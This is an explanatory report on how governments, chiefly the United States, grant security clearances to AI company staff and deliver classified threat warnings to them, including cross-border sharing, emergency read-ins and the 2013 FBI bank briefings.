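# Security clearances and classified threat briefings for AI company staff, and how warnings could cross borders

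## What is a classified warning, and who may hear it?

A classified warning is a government notice of danger, based on secret intelligence, that only people the government has approved may read or hear. Most never leave government. Some concern private firms, because a firm often owns the thing under threat and is the only party able to protect it. Banks and power companies have dealt with such warnings for years, but the companies that train the most capable AI models are newer to them.

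A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. An intelligence service has a source inside a rival state's intelligence service. The source reports that his colleagues have recruited an engineer at an AI company who has access to the company's model weights. Weights are the numbers, billions or more, that training adjusts inside a model and that hold what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model on their own machines without the developer's permission or safeguards. The company suspects nothing, but if it knew, it could withdraw the engineer's access the same day.

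The service cannot simply phone the company, because both the warning and any visible response to it endanger the source. Perhaps six people in the rival service know about the recruitment. If the company suspends the engineer, the rival will immediately try to find out which of the six talked, and the source may go to prison or worse. If the service had learned of the recruitment from an intercepted message instead, the rival would change its codes and the intercepts would stop. The caller also can't know whether the person who answers is a friend of the engineer or a second recruit.

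### What the warnings are about

A recruited employee is one of several dangers that an intelligence service might see before the company does. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that President Donald Trump had directed agencies to guard frontier models (the most advanced ones) and the data centres that power them from foreign adversaries. The warnings an AI company might need fall roughly into these kinds:

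- espionage, where outsiders plan to break in and take weights, code or research
- insiders, where someone on the staff or at a supplier is working for an outsider
- sabotage, where someone has tampered with training data, software or equipment, or means to
- copying a model through its outputs, where a rival sends it questions in bulk and trains another model on the answers
- planned misuse, where a known group intends to use the model for an attack

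Some of these warnings are easier to pass on than others. A warning about bulk copying may rest on patterns that the company could find in its own account records, and an agency can sometimes put the useful part into a releasable version, which omits sources and methods so that uncleared people may read it. A warning about the recruited engineer has little that can be left out, because the fact that one of the company's engineers works for a foreign service is already most of the secret.

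### Levels of secrecy

In the United States, the rules come from *Classified National Security Information* (2009), or Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed that December. The order remains in use. As of June 2026, the eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018), part of the official online edition of US federal regulations, still defined classified information by it. Congress has mostly stayed out of the matter. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (September 2026), Lauren Harper described a system that rests almost entirely on executive orders, with nuclear weapons information as the main exception.

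The order sets three levels of classification, based on the damage to national security that officials could reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave" damage. The official who classifies the information must be able to identify or describe that damage. Officials may classify information on subjects including intelligence sources and methods, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure relating to national security. Most classifications are set to expire after 10 to 25 years. Information that would clearly reveal a confidential human source is exempt from that limit, which suggests how agencies would treat the report about the engineer.

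Compartmented information is classified information under an extra restriction. People often speak of it as a fourth level above Top Secret, but the order allows no terms for levels beyond the three. Agencies divide their most sensitive intelligence into compartments, each with its own list of approved readers, and a Top Secret clearance does not put anyone on a list. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, controls access to what the regulations call sensitive compartmented information. The order also provides for special access programmes, which work similarly. Ordinarily, only six senior officials or their principal deputies may create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for its level are not enough.

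A warning usually takes its classification level from the report it draws on. An analyst who paraphrases a Secret report produces a Secret paraphrase, a process the order calls derivative classification. For 2017, the last year with government-wide counts, the Knight First Amendment Institute reports 58,501 original classification decisions and 49 million derivative ones, more than 800 for each original. The officer who drafts a warning for a company will usually lack the authority to lower its level. That authority belongs to the official who classified the report, that official's successor or supervisor, or someone with a written delegation. The drafter can still confine the classified part to an annex or write the warning at the lowest level possible, and the order requires this whenever practicable.

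### Clearance and access

If the service decides that the company's head of security should hear the full warning, she needs a security clearance. A clearance is a government's finding that it can trust a person with secrets up to a stated level. She cannot apply for one herself; a government agency has to nominate and sponsor her.

A clearance alone does not entitle anyone to classified information. The Department of Energy runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and its rulebook, *Personnel Security* (2022), defines a clearance as an administrative determination that someone is eligible for access. It forbids staff to give anyone access merely because of office, position or clearance. Members of Congress and federal judges need no background investigation under these rules, but each request they make for particular information still depends on whether they need it.

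Executive Order 13526 allows access to classified information only for people who have been found eligible, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know. The agreement is a contract, usually on form SF-312. According to a government briefing booklet hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, the contract makes it easier for the United States to prevent a disclosure or to respond to one with civil or administrative action. Disclosure can also carry criminal penalties, which the government must explain to everyone it grants access.

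Need to know is the hardest condition to apply to a private company. The order defines it as a determination by the executive branch that a person requires specific information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". A head of security plainly needs to know, in the ordinary sense, that a thief is on her staff, but protecting a company's property is not, on its face, a governmental function. An official must therefore treat the defence of the weights as part of the government's work, for instance because their theft would harm national security. That argument is easy to make for weights a rival state wants to steal, but weaker for a warning whose main effect would be to spare the company a commercial loss.

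Agencies also have to establish a need for access before they begin clearing someone. The Department of Energy forbids its offices from processing clearances just to build a pool of cleared employees or to prepare for unspecified classified work. A company that wants ten people cleared in case a warning comes therefore has to find an agency with a current reason to clear them.

Then there is the question of where she hears it. Nobody may take classified information out of official premises without authorisation, and an agency that shares it outside the executive branch must ensure protection equivalent to the government's own. A company can obtain a facility clearance, the approval that applies to the firm as distinct from its staff. Even so, the eCFR is explicit that a finding of company eligibility carries no authority to store secrets, so a firm may lawfully employ cleared people and still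 have no room in which to keep the document. The practical answer is often a read-in: a supervised briefing, sometimes given once only, in which a named person hears specific information on government premises. Our head of security may leave the building with the knowledge and without a page of notes. (In an emergency that threatens life or the homeland, an agency head may disclose secrets to people who are not eligible for access at all.)

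### Originator control

Whether she may receive the warning is a separate question from whether the agency that wants to brief her may give it.

By default, the order lets an agency that holds another agency's secret pass it to a third agency or a "U.S. entity" without asking the originating agency, if the recipient meets the conditions for access. The definition of a U.S. entity includes private firms that are part of the nation's critical infrastructure. It does not mention AI developers, so an AI company qualifies only if officials regard it as critical infrastructure.

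The default does not apply when the originating agency has marked the document to require its consent. For intelligence, the usual marking is ORCON (originator control), which means that whoever produced the intelligence decides who else may see it, even after sharing it. ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* requires recipients to get the originator's permission before they share ORCON material beyond its approved readers or take investigative, operational or legal action based on it. If the report on the engineer carried the marking, FBI agents who had lawfully read it could not question him based on it until the originator agreed.

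Agencies may use the marking only for certain kinds of intelligence. One is intelligence that would identify a source or method that an adversary could then defeat, if the classification level and other controls are not enough to protect it. The others are certain assessments of counterintelligence and cybersecurity risk, and foreign intelligence provided on condition that it be controlled this way. The engineer's case fits the first ground almost perfectly, and cybersecurity warnings to companies could easily fit another.

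An originator must review a request to release a warning within three days and may generally extend the decision to no more than seven. For time-critical requests, the limit is 24 hours. If the originator refuses, it must give written reasons, and the agency that asked may ultimately appeal to the Director of National Intelligence. The company has no part in this process, because it cannot request the release of a warning it does not know exists and only agencies can appeal.

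The case for originator control is that only the originator knows how exposed the source is. An FBI office in San Francisco cannot tell whether six people knew about the recruitment or sixty. Sources and partner services would also share less if they thought their information might be passed on freely. But while the originating service bears the loss if the source dies, the loss from stolen model weights falls first on the company, and an originator who refuses to share may never have to answer for it. ODNI's instruction that originators weigh the benefits of sharing against the risks of refusing is sensible, but it leaves the decision to the party with the most to lose from sharing.

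### When the secret belongs to another state

A warning may involve two governments if the source works for one country's intelligence service and the company is in another country. The holding state is the country that has the relevant intelligence. The home state is the country where the company is based, and its government could clear the company's staff. The holding state has to decide whether to tell the home state and, if it does, whether the home state may tell the company.

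Governments prepare for such exchanges with security agreements. In the standard American kind, described in the industrial security rules in the eCFR, each side promises to give the other's secrets substantially the same protection as the owner does, and accepts limits on using them and on passing them to third parties. The agreement sets out how secrets will be protected if a government later decides to send them, but it does not commit either government to share anything or authorize the release of any particular document. The public list of partners is incomplete because some governments have asked the United States not to name them.

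Two published agreements show how the consent works. The Council of the European Union's *Agreement between the European Union and the government of the United States* (2007) matches each side's classification levels, so SECRET UE corresponds to Secret. The recipient needs the sender's written approval to release the information further or use it for a new purpose. Giving it to a contractor also requires prior written consent, and both the contractor and its premises need clearance. If the two sides disagree, they can only consult each other. In the agreement, "the EU" means only the Council, its secretariat and the Commission, so a report that a French or German service sent directly to Washington would fall under whatever agreement that country has with the United States.

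The Government of Ireland's *Agreement Between The Government of The United States of America* (2003) covers only classified military information from the two defence departments. It forbids release to any government, person or firm of a third country without written approval. It requires contractors to have a cleared facility and cleared individuals with a need to know, and to undergo periodic inspections. An AI company that has never done defence work would meet few of these conditions when a warning arrived.

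American law reinforces the foreign owner's wishes. Under Executive Order 13526, officials presume that unauthorised disclosure of foreign government information causes damage, whereas they must be able to describe the damage for an American secret. But if a foreign government's own standards for protecting the information are light enough, US agencies may show it to people with a need to know who have no clearance or signed agreement. The order also treats an international organisation of governments as a "foreign government" for the purpose of sharing. An international body that warned AI companies would therefore have roughly the same status as a foreign state under American law, so the United States could send it secrets but would not have to.

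### Reports going up and warnings coming down

Information moves far more easily in the other direction, from companies to the state. In June 2026 the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* made it policy to work with private firms on hardening government and private systems against external threats. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026) says the order lets developers voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, and directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. For information going back to companies, DiMolfetta reported that the June memorandum told the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies.

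A company normally needs no clearance to report strange logins, because the records are its own and the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. But once an agency combines those records with intelligence, the result can be classified. In the invented case, the company might tell the FBI about one engineer's odd downloads, and an analyst might match them to the source's report. The company might then not be allowed to read a conclusion that relied on its own evidence.

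The two flows also interfere with each other. To judge whether the source is right, investigators would like to see the engineer's access records, which the company holds. But asking for one named employee's records gives the company most of the warning before anyone with the authority to release it has agreed.

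## How does a company employee get a security clearance for threat briefings?

An employee of an American company can ordinarily get a clearance in one of two ways. If the employer does classified work for a government agency, that agency sponsors the company and its staff. The other route is for people at banks, power companies and other critical infrastructure whose employers don't do classified work. Officials created this second route to share sensitive information about protecting infrastructure, so it is the closer fit for the head of security in the invented case of the recruited engineer.

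### Clearance through a government contract

The contract route runs through the National Industrial Security Program, the rules under which private firms handle federal secrets. According to the eCFR, a company needs a sponsor because it cannot apply for approval itself. The sponsor may be an agency that wants the company for classified work or an already approved company, such as a main contractor bringing in a supplier. The company must exist under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of complying with its legal obligations. Its senior managers need clearances at least as high as the company's own approval, and foreign ownership can delay or block the application.

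Under the regulations, a "contract" can be a licence, memorandum of understanding or other agreement, so an agency could in principle sponsor an AI company because of an agreement to test its models. An agency may also seek limited approval for a single, narrowly defined purpose. The general rules let an agency award a contract before approval, as long as the classified part waits for it, but some departments are stricter. The Department of Commerce's *Industrial Security Program* reserves classified contracts for companies whose facility clearance is already active.

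Once approved, the company must have a trained and cleared security officer and run a programme to detect insider threats. Government reviewers inspect the company repeatedly, sometimes without notice. Any computer system that processes classified information needs its own approval, in addition to the one for storing documents. A defence supplier can accept all this as part of its business, but a company that only wants to hear warnings would get little in return.

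The contract also affects what the company's cleared staff may learn. Agencies must keep the number of cleared employees to the minimum the work requires, and each person's need to know comes from assigned duties. An engineer cleared to install a model on a military network has a need to know about that network, but not necessarily about a foreign plan to steal the model's weights. His clearance would still save time, because agencies generally have to accept one another's clearances. An agency with a warning for his company would only have to decide whether he needed to know it.

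### The legal basis for clearing staff without a contract

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has sponsored clearances for infrastructure staff since 2006, according to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Private Sector Clearance Program* (2018). Most of the present legal basis came later, and DHS's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, from 2023, traces it:

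- Executive Order 13549 (2010) set up a programme for sharing classified information with state, local, tribal and private-sector bodies, with the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge.
- Executive Order 13636 (2013) told the Secretary to speed up clearances for infrastructure staff. Priority went to infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects.
- Congress put the clearance process into statute in December 2014, in what is now 6 U.S.C. 662.
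- Executive Order 13691 (2015) designated the department's cybersecurity operations centre as a critical infrastructure protection programme and made the department responsible for sharing classified cybersecurity information under it.

The last of these orders also has its own short regulation, 32 CFR 117.22, *DHS CCIPP*. Under it, the Secretary has authority to decide who is eligible for a clearance and to manage the sharing of classified information with private partners for cybersecurity.

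Two programmes operate on this basis. The Private Sector Clearance Program clears individuals. Its nominations are for Secret clearances, although the form has a space for the level requested and DHS's later paperwork provides for upgrades, so a higher level seems possible in some cases. The employer receives no approval of its own and gains no right to store anything. (By 2023 the department's documents had begun to describe the programme under the longer name of the State, Local, Tribal and Private Sector clearance programme.)

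DHS uses the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program (CCIPP) to share classified cybersecurity information with employees of firms that own or operate critical infrastructure. An executive signs a security agreement with DHS, and the company names a cleared contact who keeps its records up to date. DHS then takes on duties similar to those of a company's own security officer, which removes much of the burden of the contract route. Neither the CCIPP regulation nor the general industrial security rules set a clearance level for the programme.

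CCIPP offers this lighter treatment only to companies that do not need to store classified information, have no other agreement that requires access to it, and do not already have approval. An AI company that sells to classified customers is therefore ineligible. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, runs both programmes and uses the same nomination form for them. In a notice about the form, CISA (2023) explained that the individual programme is also meant for people without a federal job or contract. A large AI developer with defence business would normally have to use the contract route, even for warnings unrelated to the contract.

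### Whom the Secretary may add

Section 662 of the U.S. Code, *Clearances*, requires the Secretary to make the clearance application process available to four groups: representatives of sector coordinating councils (industry bodies that deal with the government on behalf of, say, banking or water), representatives of the sectors' information-sharing organisations, owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and "any other person that the Secretary determines ...".

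The fourth group matters to AI companies because it is uncertain whether they belong to any of the other three. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) counted 16 designated sectors, including information technology, but AI has no sector of its own. The statutory definition also requires that a system's "incapacity or destruction" have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. Stealing model weights neither incapacitates nor destroys the model, because the company's copy keeps running. The harm comes from what the thief does with the stolen copy. A plot to sabotage a model that hospitals or power companies rely on would fit the definition better.

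The Secretary can avoid this argument by finding that a particular person at an AI company is an appropriate applicant. This requires no new law or seventeenth sector. The finding lets that person apply, but does not guarantee a clearance or a briefing. The power also applies to individuals, whereas the industrial security rules describe CCIPP as a programme for companies that own or operate critical infrastructure. The safest reading is that the Secretary could already put an AI company's head of security through the individual programme, but might still have to classify the company as critical infrastructure before using CCIPP.

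The coordinating councils, another of the groups named in section 662, have become harder to rely on. In March 2025 DHS ended the legal framework that had supported confidential meetings between the government and infrastructure companies since 2006. The Congressional Research Service noted that press reports in early 2026 suggested officials were considering a replacement. The law still names the councils, but an AI company trying to reach the government through one would face uncertain rules.

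### From nomination to briefing

The process starts when a federal employee nominates the head of security. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Critical Infrastructure Private Sector Clearance Program* (2011) gives the fullest public account of the steps that follow, and later documents update it. A nominee must be a leader in her sector, a subject-matter expert, or an infrastructure owner, operator or senior corporate official with the authority to make changes. In 2018 the nominators included DHS's sector liaisons, officials from the agencies responsible for each sector, and Protective Security Advisors, who work with infrastructure owners around the country. A company that wants an employee cleared has to persuade one of these officials to nominate them.

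The nominator and the nominee complete DHS Form 9014 together. It covers the nominee's name, employer, job, sector and citizenship, the level of clearance she needs and why. DHS estimates that the nominee's part takes ten minutes. The nominator must justify the request in writing and describe its scope, then get a senior official's approval. In 2018 that official was an assistant secretary, but under the 2023 procedure it is the head of the nominator's division or mission support office. The 2018 procedure also required the nominator to relay any refusal or request for more information.

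DHS collects the nominee's Social Security number and her date and place of birth only after approval, to avoid gathering sensitive data on people it will not sponsor. Staff use these details to open an account in an online system, where she completes Standard Form 86, the long questionnaire for national security positions. She also provides fingerprints and authorises a credit check. She certifies that her answers are true, and knowingly giving a false one is a crime.

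DHS's personnel security office then runs initial checks, including an FBI fingerprint check, and may grant an interim clearance while the full background investigation continues. The Office of Personnel Management carried out these investigations in 2011, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, now handles most federal investigations. The DHS office decides whether to grant the clearance after it receives the investigation file. The people who run the clearance programme learn the outcome but do not see the file. Applicants who are turned down receive written instructions on how to challenge the decision and correct their records.

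If she is approved, she signs the nondisclosure agreement and takes security training every year. She can then attend briefings, including those held by other agencies. DHS's 2011 assessment describes how this works for a Treasury briefing for the financial sector. The programme sends the Treasury the names, employers, locations and business email addresses of the relevant people on its roster. The personnel security office handles any sensitive details needed to confirm a clearance.

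Each invitation still depends on her need to know, so she might hold the clearance for years and hear nothing about her own company.

### Keeping a clearance and losing it

For decades, agencies reinvestigated cleared people at fixed intervals. DCSA stopped most of these reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees federal vetting. With a few exceptions, DCSA now enrols people in continuous vetting, in which automated checks of official and other records alert security staff to possible problems between investigations.

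Continuous vetting can catch a problem years earlier, but it also keeps producing alerts that somebody has to resolve. The trade site ClearanceJobs reported from a meeting of the government's advisory committee on industrial security that DCSA had enrolled roughly 984,000 people from industry by mid-2026. Industry representatives at the meeting complained that an open alert could stop an employee from moving to a new contract or programme, and that they had no reliable estimate of when the agency would close it. They also wanted DCSA to involve company security officers sooner, since those officers know whether an employee still works at the company and how to reach her.

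An employee who leaves her company may lose her clearance. DHS sponsors her because of her current employment, and she must tell the department if that changes so that it can decide whether she still needs access. Form 9014 has separate categories for a change of company and for reinstatement. Someone who previously held a clearance may not have to start again, since the 2011 assessment describes a two-year window in which a former Secret Service employee, for example, could have one reinstated. But if a head of security moves to a rival AI developer, neither company can count on having a cleared person right away. Her old employer needs a new nominee, and her new one needs DHS to agree that her new job justifies access.

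### How long it takes

The two most useful sets of figures from 2026 measure different groups. The Performance Accountability Council's figures cover national security positions across the executive branch and leave out the slowest tenth of cases. The figures DCSA presented to the advisory committee cover contractors and include every case in the average.

| Measure | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
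| All agencies, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 148 days | 85 days |
| Government target for that measure | 75 days | 40 days |
| Contractors, all cases, mid-2026 | 243 days | 197 days |
| Contractors: starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Contractors: investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Contractors: decision after the investigation | 126 days | 117 days |

The council's "high risk" and "moderate risk" categories are slightly wider than the column headings, because they include more than the positions that need Top Secret and Secret clearances.

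As the last row shows, contractors now wait longer for an official to decide on a finished investigation than for the investigation itself. Industry had already complained about this in March, when LaToya Coleman, speaking for a working group on clearances, asked DCSA to explain the rising decision times, according to the advisory committee's meeting report (NISPPAC, 2026).

Neither set of figures separates out the infrastructure programmes. DHS decides those cases itself, so the contractors' wait for a decision may not apply to them. It is reasonable to plan for a Secret clearance to take several months, though it could take much less or much more time. Paperwork mistakes can add to the wait. In the spring quarter of 2026, 2.9% of cases were rejected for problems such as missing fingerprints or incomplete forms, and each took an average of 12.5 days to fix.

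The trend is also unclear. On the council's measure, the time for the Top Secret group fell from 205 days to 148 in one quarter. Before that, average times for initial Top Secret clearances had lengthened from fiscal year 2022 to 2025, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The improvement may not last. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows DCSA's pending investigations rising from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year, partly because of alerts from continuous vetting.

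The underlying data have problems too. A 2023 review of seven intelligence organisations, which GAO cited in a later report, found that several did not record their processing times accurately and that the organisations did not calculate them in the same way. *DCSA Processing Times*, by Ashley Jones, a writer for a job board for cleared workers, points out that the council first reported 104 days for Secret clearances in the last quarter of 2025, then reported 92 for the same quarter three months later without mentioning the change. One of the council's two reports for spring 2026 gives an investigation time of 67 days for the fastest 90% of cases in the Top Secret group, while the other gives 60 days for the same quarter.

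AI may shorten some of this work. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, June 2026) quotes a DCSA official who described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and then bring the result to a human. The headline's "months to hours" cannot describe the whole process, because DCSA's investigations for the Top Secret group still averaged 82 days across all cases between April and June, not counting the time to reach a decision. If AI mainly speeds up record checks, the largest delay for contractors, which comes later, would remain. A separate automated service, eVetting, addresses that later stage by deciding simpler cases without a manual review. The council credits it with getting people to work weeks faster, and 39 of a planned 68 agencies had adopted it.

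Even if the clearance process met every target, it would be too slow to warn a company about a theft planned for next week. The company needs to have someone cleared beforehand, or an agency has to use the exceptional rules for temporary access.

### How many people the infrastructure route serves

The infrastructure programmes are small. In 2023 DHS expected about 550 nominations a year, 110 fewer than in its previous estimate. An even split across 16 sectors would be about 34 people in each. DHS did not say how many nominees it went on to clear or how many people held a clearance at the time.

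The cost is also small. DHS estimated that the programme costs the government $301,584 a year, or about $550 per nomination. That pays for the equivalent of one and a half employees to run the programme, but not for the background investigations. The nominees' time came to roughly $10,000 in total. Sponsoring a few dozen more people from AI companies would add very little to DHS's spending, so cost is a poor explanation for not doing it.

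CISA's staffing may be the tighter limit. In September 2026, DiMolfetta reported that the agency, which sponsors clearances for companies, was rebuilding its workforce after the previous year's cuts and had about 250 prospective hires waiting for their own clearances (*CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*, 2026). Nick Andersen, its acting director, was giving priority to operational teams and regional staff. The regional hires could help, since Protective Security Advisors work in the regions and can nominate people for clearances.

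Companies that take the contract route deal mainly with DCSA. It aims to vet companies for facility clearances and foreign influence within 14 days of receiving a complete package in 90% of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. Their employees' clearances take additional time.

### Clearances in other countries

Other governments also require a sponsor or a formal arrangement with the state, but they differ in how easily a company without government work can get one.

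Japan's Act on the Protection and Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information took effect in May 2025. It lets ministries share sensitive government information about critical infrastructure and supply chains with companies that meet security standards and sign an agreement to protect it. Employees who will handle the information must consent to a government background assessment, and a favourable result is valid for up to ten years. The agreement can cover only the sharing of information, so a Japanese AI company would not necessarily have to sell anything to the state first, but a ministry would have to want to share information with it.

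In the United Kingdom, a Cabinet Office unit called United Kingdom Security Vetting handles most clearances. The usual levels are Security Check, for regular access to SECRET material, and the more intrusive Developed Vetting, for TOP SECRET. An applicant needs a sponsor, which must be an organisation with a post that requires the clearance.

Canada changed its disclosure rules instead. Until 2024, the law largely confined the Canadian Security Intelligence Service to sharing its intelligence within the federal government. Bill C-70, which became law that June, allows the service to give information to companies, universities and others outside government to help them withstand threats. The service must already have given the information to a relevant federal department, and it cannot use this power to share personal information about Canadians other than the recipient. The power could cover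 a warning that foreign spies were trying to recruit AI researchers, but the service would need another legal basis to name a Canadian engineer to the company.

The European Union has rules for protecting its own classified information but no service to vet company staff, so it relies on its member states' national security authorities to clear people and firms. An EU institution with a classified warning for an AI company in Paris would therefore need France to have cleared someone there. Likewise, if an international alerting body had no vetting system of its own, the company's home state would decide which employees could hear the warning.

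## How does a classified warning reach a company when hours matter?

An ordinary clearance takes months. Suppose the source in the rival service now reports that the recruited engineer will copy the model weights tomorrow night, and the company's head of security has no clearance. American agencies have three quicker ways to give her the warning: temporary eligibility, a one-time read-in, and a clause for emergencies. They differ mainly in how much the agency must check before it talks to her.

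### Temporary eligibility

Temporary eligibility, often called an interim clearance, lets someone see classified information before her background investigation is finished. Its legal basis is Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995. The regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, allows it when official work can't wait for the investigation and the final decision. The agency may withdraw it at any time if investigators find something unfavourable. ODNI's *Temporary Eligibility* (2020) sets the requirements for the whole executive branch and also covers one-time access.

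Under the Department of Energy's published rules, before the department grants temporary access to Top Secret information, its security office must review the person's completed questionnaire, verify her citizenship, and finish FBI fingerprint and name checks and a search of the national crime database. An expedited investigation must already be under way. The department tells her in writing that her access depends on the investigation's outcome, and she cannot appeal if the department cancels her access.

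These checks are much lighter than a full investigation but still take time. Before ODNI issued its directive, ClearanceJobs reported that interim decisions took 35 days on average. That might be fast enough for a threat that builds over several months, but not for an attack expected the next night.

A person who already holds a clearance can get access faster. Under the Energy Department's rules, an urgent need can justify access one level above her existing clearance for up to 180 days. The access covers only specific, identifiable information, and a fully cleared person supervises it. A similar rule elsewhere would help someone with a Secret clearance from DHS if the warning about her company turned out to be Top Secret.

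### One-time read-ins

The one-time access rules allow a read-in without a full background investigation. At the Energy Department, the request must include a statement of compelling need explaining why the person or situation requires access, how the government would benefit, what information the person would see and on which dates. For a Secret briefing, the security office collects basic personal details, including any police record and earlier clearances, and searches two government clearance databases and the crime database. For Top Secret, it also asks about foreign contacts, relatives and travel, and adds an FBI name check and a search of intelligence records.

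If the results are acceptable, she receives a security briefing and signs a nondisclosure agreement before hearing anything secret. The department debriefs her as soon as she no longer needs access, and within a year at the latest. The department records the access and its dates only in its own system, and the approval does not bind other agencies. Only US citizens qualify. If the intelligence carries an originator-control marking, the originator must consent before she hears it.

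Other agencies may be stricter. According to a Defense Department training course on USALearning, only government personnel can get one-time access, it goes one level above their existing eligibility, and they can't get it again for 365 days. If the course is right, the head of security could get a read-in from one department but not from another holding the same report. Practice may be looser. ClearanceJobs relayed an account that the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office used a "24-hour clearance" to bring company staff into classified discussions, but the site could not find out which provision the office relied on.

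The government has also used read-ins for large groups. In February 2018, officials from all 50 states attended classified briefings in Washington on threats to elections, though many had no clearance. ODNI told reporters that they had received a "one-time limited read-in" for a specific briefing, according to CyberScoop's *ODNI holds classified briefings on election security for all 50 states*. The officials were already coming to Washington for their annual conferences, so the organisers could plan the briefings around a known date and place.

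### The emergency clause

If lives are in immediate danger or the country's defence requires it, section 4.2(b) of Executive Order 13526 lets an agency head or any designee share classified information with people who could not normally receive it. The clause expressly includes information that the originating agency has marked as needing its consent to share, so an agency holding another agency's warning can tell the company first and the originator afterwards.

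The regulation that implements the clause, reproduced in FindLaw's *Emergency authority* (2025), sets these conditions:

- The agency must disclose the absolute minimum needed and limit the number of people who receive it.
- It must use approved government channels, or other means if time is short.
- It must tell recipients what is classified and how to protect it, brief them on their duty not to disclose it, and obtain signed nondisclosure agreements.
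- Physical custody of the material must stay with the federal government in all but the most extraordinary circumstances.
- The agency must notify the originator within 72 hours or as soon as the emergency permits, and no later than 30 days after the disclosure.

The notice to the originator also serves as the record of the disclosure. It describes what the agency disclosed, to whom, how and why, how the recipients are protecting the information, and what briefings they received. It includes copies of the signed agreements. The information stays classified throughout.

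An FBI agent could therefore drive to the head of security's house, have her sign the form at the kitchen table, tell her about the engineer and take all the paperwork away. It is less clear whether the theft of model weights meets the test. A plot to sabotage a model that controls hospital equipment would threaten lives. Stolen weights might help a rival state build weapons or attack infrastructure, but perhaps months later, so the agency would have to rely on the clause's other ground, "defense of the homeland". Its lawyers should decide whether that ground covers theft before a warning arrives. The agency should also name a night duty officer as a designee, since the clause saves little time if nobody on duty overnight can invoke it.

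The clause may also lead agencies to put less into the reports they share, because they know other agencies can override their markings. It is unclear whether the clause covers intelligence from a foreign service. It refers to markings by an originating American agency, and the United States may have separately promised the foreign state not to pass the information on without its consent.

### The bank attacks of 2012–13

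The best-documented use of temporary access for companies came during a long series of distributed denial-of-service attacks on American banks. In such an attack, many computers flood a website with traffic until customers can't reach it. ACSS, an association of sanctions specialists, citing the later indictment, wrote that the attacks began in December 2011 and were sporadic until September 2012, when they became almost weekly. They usually came between Tuesday and Thursday, during business hours, and reached 140 gigabits of data a second.

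That was as much as three times what some victims' servers could handle. Prosecutors counted about 46 financial institutions and companies as victims and at least 176 days of attacks before the campaign ended around May 2013. On some days, hundreds of thousands of customers could not get into their accounts online. WeLiveSecurity's *FBI shares info on cyber attacks with US banks* (2013) cited an NBC count of 15 major banks whose sites were offline for a combined 249 hours. The attacks did not put customers' accounts at risk, but the banks spent millions of dollars to get back online and stay online.

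In April 2013, the FBI gave scores of bank executives and security officers one-day clearances and brought them to more than 40 of its field offices to join a classified video conference. Richard McFeely, who ran the bureau's criminal and cyber investigations, said at a Reuters event the following month that the conference covered "who was behind the keyboards" (Joseph Menn for Reuters, carried by Carrier Management, 2013). He would not say what the banks had heard, or whether Iran was responsible, as US intelligence officials had alleged. He admitted that the FBI had been "terrible" at keeping targeted companies informed.

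McFeely's Senate testimony, *Cybersecurity* (2013), gives a slightly different figure. He said in June that the FBI and the Treasury had briefed executives of more than 40 banks. The two figures are compatible, since one counts offices and the other banks, but the press sometimes conflated them. American Banker's headline, *FBI Gave 40 Bankers Classified Cyberattack Briefings*, refers to 40 bankers rather than 40 banks.

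Using the field offices was probably the most valuable part of the arrangement. A one-day clearance would have been little use to a security officer in Charlotte if she had to fly to Washington for the briefing. The FBI had 56 field offices and could connect many of them at once by secure video, so most recipients needed only a local trip.

The episode is weaker evidence that a read-in can be fast. The briefing came about seven months after the attacks became near-weekly, and neither McFeely's testimony nor the Reuters report gives the time between the FBI's decision to brief the banks and the conference. Neither source names the legal provision behind the one-day clearances, though the description closely fits one-time access. The subject was also less urgent than a specific theft. Learning who was attacking them could help the banks judge how long the campaign might last, but it would not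 by itself block any traffic.

Separately, the FBI and DHS shared information that could help block the traffic. By May, they had sent 129 countries some 130,000 internet addresses connected with the attacks, so that authorities there could clean infected computers. In June, McFeely put the total since October 2012 at nearly 168,000 addresses, sent to more than 130 countries, and said this had made the attacks less effective. Since the list could go to 130 governments, it did not need to wait for anyone in a bank to receive a clearance.

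### Liaison staff

An agency can already have a cleared company employee in the building when a warning arrives, rather than rushing one through checks afterwards. Britain does a version of this through Industry 100, a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. Companies lend the NCSC staff for between one day a week and one day a month and keep paying their salaries. Every participant needs a Security Check clearance. According to the NCSC, 43 people joined in the year to October 2025, bringing the total to a record 160, and energy had overtaken finance as the most heavily represented critical infrastructure sector.

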